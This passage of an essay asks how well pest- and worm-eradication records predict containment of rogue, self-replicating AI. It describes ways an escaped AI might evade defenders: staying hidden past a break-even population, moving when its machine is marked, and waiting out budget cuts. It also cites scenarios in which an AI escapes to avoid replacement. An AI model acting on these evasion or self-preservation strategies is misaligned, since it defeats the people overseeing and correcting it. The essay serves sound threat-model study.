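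In Marchioro and Faccoli's own example, a resident of Cornuda, a small Italian town, reported a sick maple in a private garden in 2009. Inspectors went on to check more than 36,000 trees twice a year, and workers felled 2,361, about half of which had beetles. Inspectors found no sign of the beetle from 2016 on, and officials declared it eradicated from the area in 2020. The main costs came to about €920,000.

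Invasive ants have been harder to eradicate. Sakamoto, Kumagai and Goka (2017), in *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant*, count only 10 to 15 documented eradications in a century of attempts. Many campaigns failed because they could not stop the ants from spreading. The count does not give a success rate, because it omits the total number of campaigns.

Computer worms can also last for years. Conficker began spreading in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw it exploited, and infected millions of computers. More than a decade later, security companies were still finding it on hundreds of thousands of machines. By then it did little harm, partly because companies and researchers had worked together to contain it by blocking the web addresses it contacted for instructions.

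A forecaster who took all these cases at face value would conclude that containment is the usual outcome, elimination is limited to particular regions, eradication is rare, and early action matters most.

### Which parts carry over to AI

The advice to act early holds for AI because it depends on how fast something spreads compared with how fast people can remove it. Suppose defenders can remove 1,000 rogue copies a day, and the population doubles every three days, which is growth of 26 percent a day. A population of 3,000 adds about 780 copies a day, so the defenders can eliminate it, but a population of 5,000 adds 1,300 a day and keeps growing despite the removals. The break-even point is about 3,850 copies, which a single copy and its descendants would reach in 36 days.

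Officials fighting the screwworm face a limit of this kind. Factories in Panama and Mexico produce about 200 million sterile flies a week, too few for an outbreak that now stretches from Texas almost to California. According to Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026), the US Department of Agriculture shifted releases towards Arizona and New Mexico, and more cases then turned up in South Texas. A new factory in Texas, estimated to cost $600 million, should open in April 2027 but will need time to reach full production.

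An AI that can plan could stay hidden until its numbers had passed the break-even point, which makes early action both more valuable and harder. By contrast, the beetles in Cornuda left large round holes in the trees that a gardener could see.

The expectation that elimination will be local also holds for misaligned AI, because newcomers can enter a cleared area whether or not they can plan. Panama is a good place for a barrier because it is a narrow strip of land between two oceans. The internet has no such narrow entry point, but a company network with only a few outside connections does. Companies may therefore find it easier than countries to keep rogue copies out.

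It is less certain that containment will last, because rogue copies can become more dangerous without becoming more numerous. When people fail to contain an ant species, they live with the ants and can try again later, but rogue copies might use what they have gained to prevent another attempt.

People can also mistake a lull for containment. The screwworm outbreak seemed to be under control when officials found only four new infestations in August and three in September. Sonja Swiger, an entomologist at Texas A&M, explains that the summer was too hot and dry for the flies. As the weather cooled, the count rose to 36 in October and 104 in November. Temperature is easy to check, but it would be much harder to discover why a rogue AI had become inactive.

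### Why the success rates do not carry over

Published eradication rates are too optimistic a guide to stopping a rogue AI in one respect, because people choose which pests to attack and prefer easy ones. If managers face 100 infestations, try to clear only the 20 easiest and succeed with 10, they can report a success rate of 50 percent although 90 infestations remain. According to Marchioro and Faccoli, a good target reproduces and spreads slowly, has few kinds of host and is easy to detect even when rare. A rogue AI might have none of these traits, and people could not leave it alone just because it looked difficult.

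Past eradications are also too optimistic a guide because none of the targets resisted on purpose. When Cornuda's inspectors found an infested tree in summer, they marked it and left it standing until winter, since felling it would have driven adult beetles to other trees. The beetles could not understand the marks, but an AI that learned its machine had been marked for removal would have a strong reason to move to another.

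The closest thing to deliberate resistance in these campaigns comes from people. In September 2024 the Taliban banned house-to-house polio vaccination in Afghanistan, which had recorded only six cases in 2023. In Pakistan, militants have attacked vaccinators and the police who guard them. A former UNICEF official told VOA that malnutrition and poor public awareness also contribute to Afghanistan's polio problem, so the ban may not explain the whole increase in cases. Still, polio suggests that organised obstruction in a few places can delay a worldwide campaign in its last stage.

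In other respects, past eradication rates are too pessimistic a guide to eradicating a misaligned AI. Mozilla can send a repair to hundreds of millions of browsers, whereas no pest manager could protect every host at once. In Cornuda, Italy, inspectors looking for beetles had to examine each tree through binoculars. Governments would presumably also spend far more on a dangerous AI than Italy spent on beetles. However, patches may help less than this suggests, because many computer owners never installed one that was available before the Conficker worm appeared.

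The combined effect can be written in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds against rogue AI = odds in the record × *s* × *r* × *u*

Here *s* corrects for the choice of easy targets and *r* for deliberate resistance, so both are below 1. The factor *u* corrects for defenders' greater ability to repair machines and pay for the work, so it is above 1. If *s* and *r* were each one half, a *u* of 4 would cancel them. The record would be too optimistic if *u* were smaller and too pessimistic if it were larger. Nobody has measured any of the three factors, so a forecaster may know that the record is biased but not in which direction.

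### When the opponent can react to the forecast

Even if forecasters could correct for all this, they could rely on a base rate only if the process did not respond to the forecast or to the measures people take because of it. Weather forecasts meet this condition when the measure is carrying an umbrella, which does not affect whether it rains. But if a goalkeeper notices that a striker aims 80 percent of penalties to the left and starts diving left every time, the striker will soon aim to the right. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar objection to economic forecasts in 1976, arguing that a pattern seen under one policy may disappear under another because people adjust.

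Suppose defenders have caught 100 rogue copies, 80 on rented servers and 20 on home devices. They move all their searchers to rented servers and expect to catch 80 percent of future copies. If the copies notice and move to home devices, the number caught falls towards zero, which the defenders could easily mistake for success. The 80 percent figure was also misleading from the start, because it described only the copies they had caught.

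A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Governments may respond to a confident prediction of containment by cutting the budget that made containment possible, or to an alarming prediction by taking measures that prevent the predicted outcome. Disease forecasters have this problem too, but a misaligned AI, unlike a virus, could also read the forecast and wait for the cuts.

Base rates can still be useful against opponents who plan. Insurers use them to set premiums for burglary and fraud, even though burglars and fraudsters respond to locks and checks. Both sides have been adapting to each other for so long that the overall rates usually change slowly. Forecasters might eventually have similar figures for rogue AI, but they would need many incidents involving comparable models and defences. Models now change too fast for that, as the steep rise in success rates in Palisade's replication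 tests showed.

### What scenarios and games can show

Unlike a base rate, a scenario can show how each side responds to the other. Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) is a variation on *AI 2027*, a widely read story about very rapid AI progress. In it, rogue AI starts to spread in mid-2026, after a developer releases a capable open model. The number of copies reaches about 100,000 by November 2026, a million by the following spring and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

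Governments in the story could remove all the copies only by shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much, so they monitor computing power and target the most harmful copies. In October 2027 a far more capable system escapes because its developer plans to replace it. The United States and China respond by jointly building an aligned superintelligence. The escaped system's successor has fewer resources than its opponents, and both sides fear mutual destruction, so it accepts a settlement that gives it territory in space.

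By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a rogue population anywhere near 100,000. The figure depends on a broad definition of "rogue". In the story, 70 percent of the copies try to earn money, mostly for the people who deployed them, and another 20 percent carry out cyberwarfare for governments. If a rogue AI has to act against its operator's intentions, fewer than half of the 100,000 would count.

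The growth is slower than in the replication experiments. A tenfold increase in about five months means doubling roughly every six weeks, while Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. According to a reply in the comments on the LessWrong version of *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, there could be a few million copies at most, because the model that most of them run by then is so large.

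While preparing the scenario, Ånestrand compared four earlier stories in *What if Agent-4 breaks out*. In two of them, the AI escapes unnoticed and goes on to defeat or destroy humanity. In another, the first rogue AIs are weak and widely known, and they play only a small part in what follows. The stories also differ on whether an escaped AI can get enough computing power to improve itself and whether advanced robots already exist. Ånestrand did not try to judge which story is most plausible. The writers chose the endings, so two catastrophes in four stories do not imply a 50 percent chance of catastrophe.

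The comparison was also useful for predicting how the escaped system would behave. Ånestrand concluded that it would probably lie low, because attacking openly might provoke a worldwide shutdown of AI chips. A forecaster could not infer this from a table of past eradications.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, describes a tabletop exercise in Washington that was also based on *AI 2027*. The players included AI specialists and former officials. When an AI openly went rogue, they unplugged AI servers all over the world, which also switched off the AI systems that might have helped them. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. When the players reviewed the game, they largely agreed that this AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, so they considered the game lost.

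The exercise revealed two faults in the plan, however likely such a crisis is. A shutdown that takes months gives an AI months to hide, and the shutdown can also leave the defenders without the means to fight it. The defeat is weaker evidence, since it was the players' opinion of what would happen next. It also depended on the assumption that a very capable AI could run on a few computers. If the AI had needed a data centre, the shutdown might have stopped it, although its files could have survived. Players could repeat the game with only that assumption changed to find out how much it matters.

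Detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less likely to happen exactly as written. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is about 11 percent. The ending may be more likely than that, because other sequences could lead to it.

*Dynamical models of AI governability*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes competition between cooperative and uncooperative AI systems. Its mathematical model varies many assumptions at once, so readers can see which combinations lead to which outcomes. The paper leaves open whether uncooperative systems will spread better, as Hendrycks believes. Its central estimate gives neither side an advantage, and it tries a wide range of values in both directions. The share of runs that end well is a probability only if the ranges of values tested reflect how likely each value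 is.

### A forecast for each level of ability

Two forecasters could agree on everything in the biological record and still disagree about containing a misaligned AI because they imagine AIs of different ability. They would do better to forecast containment separately for each level of ability, then discuss how likely each level is.

Most of the biological evidence on eradication still applies to a replicator with no foresight, such as a program that installs copies of an AI model by a fixed routine. This includes the evidence on reproduction numbers, chance extinction, the link between an infestation's size and the chance of clearing it, and how resistance evolves. Defenders should expect to contain such a replicator, and to eliminate it from well-run networks if they start early. They could be more successful than pest managers because they can patch many machines at once and the replicator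 does not resist on purpose. Judging by Conficker, however, they should not expect to eradicate it while neglected machines remain.

If a misaligned AI can plan but is weaker than its opponents, the evidence about spread from past eradications still applies, so it remains important to act early and keep out new arrivals. Average success rates are less useful than cases in which people resisted or the target learned, such as the polio campaign and the removal of goats from Raoul Island. Fraud and organised crime may be a better guide than past eradications, because both sides plan and one usually has more resources.

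Forecasters can reasonably expect defenders to contain a weaker planner as long as the defenders keep their lead and keep searching. A year with no detected activity should raise defenders' confidence much less than it would with a pest. Elimination is plausible where an owner can rebuild every machine, but eradication would be hard to confirm. Well-informed people may disagree about the odds, as METR's staff did about large-scale replication. Forecasters would also have to revise their estimates whenever a stronger open-weight model is released, because the AI's copies might switch to it.

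People were the better planners in all of these eradication campaigns, so the success rates are almost no help in forecasting conflict with an AI that plans better than all its opponents. The closest biological evidence is what happened to other species when people were the stronger side. Hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow within about 30 years of its discovery. People have tried for centuries to get rid of rats and mostly failed, and they have never tried to exterminate most other species. The outcome for people might similarly depend on the AI's goals and how hard people were to remove.

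However well a rogue AI plans, it needs hardware and power, and its population shrinks if it loses more copies than it adds. A forecast that it will be contained would have to rely on physical limits like these, on an agreement the AI had reason to keep, or on aligned AI capable enough to make the rogue AI the weaker side.
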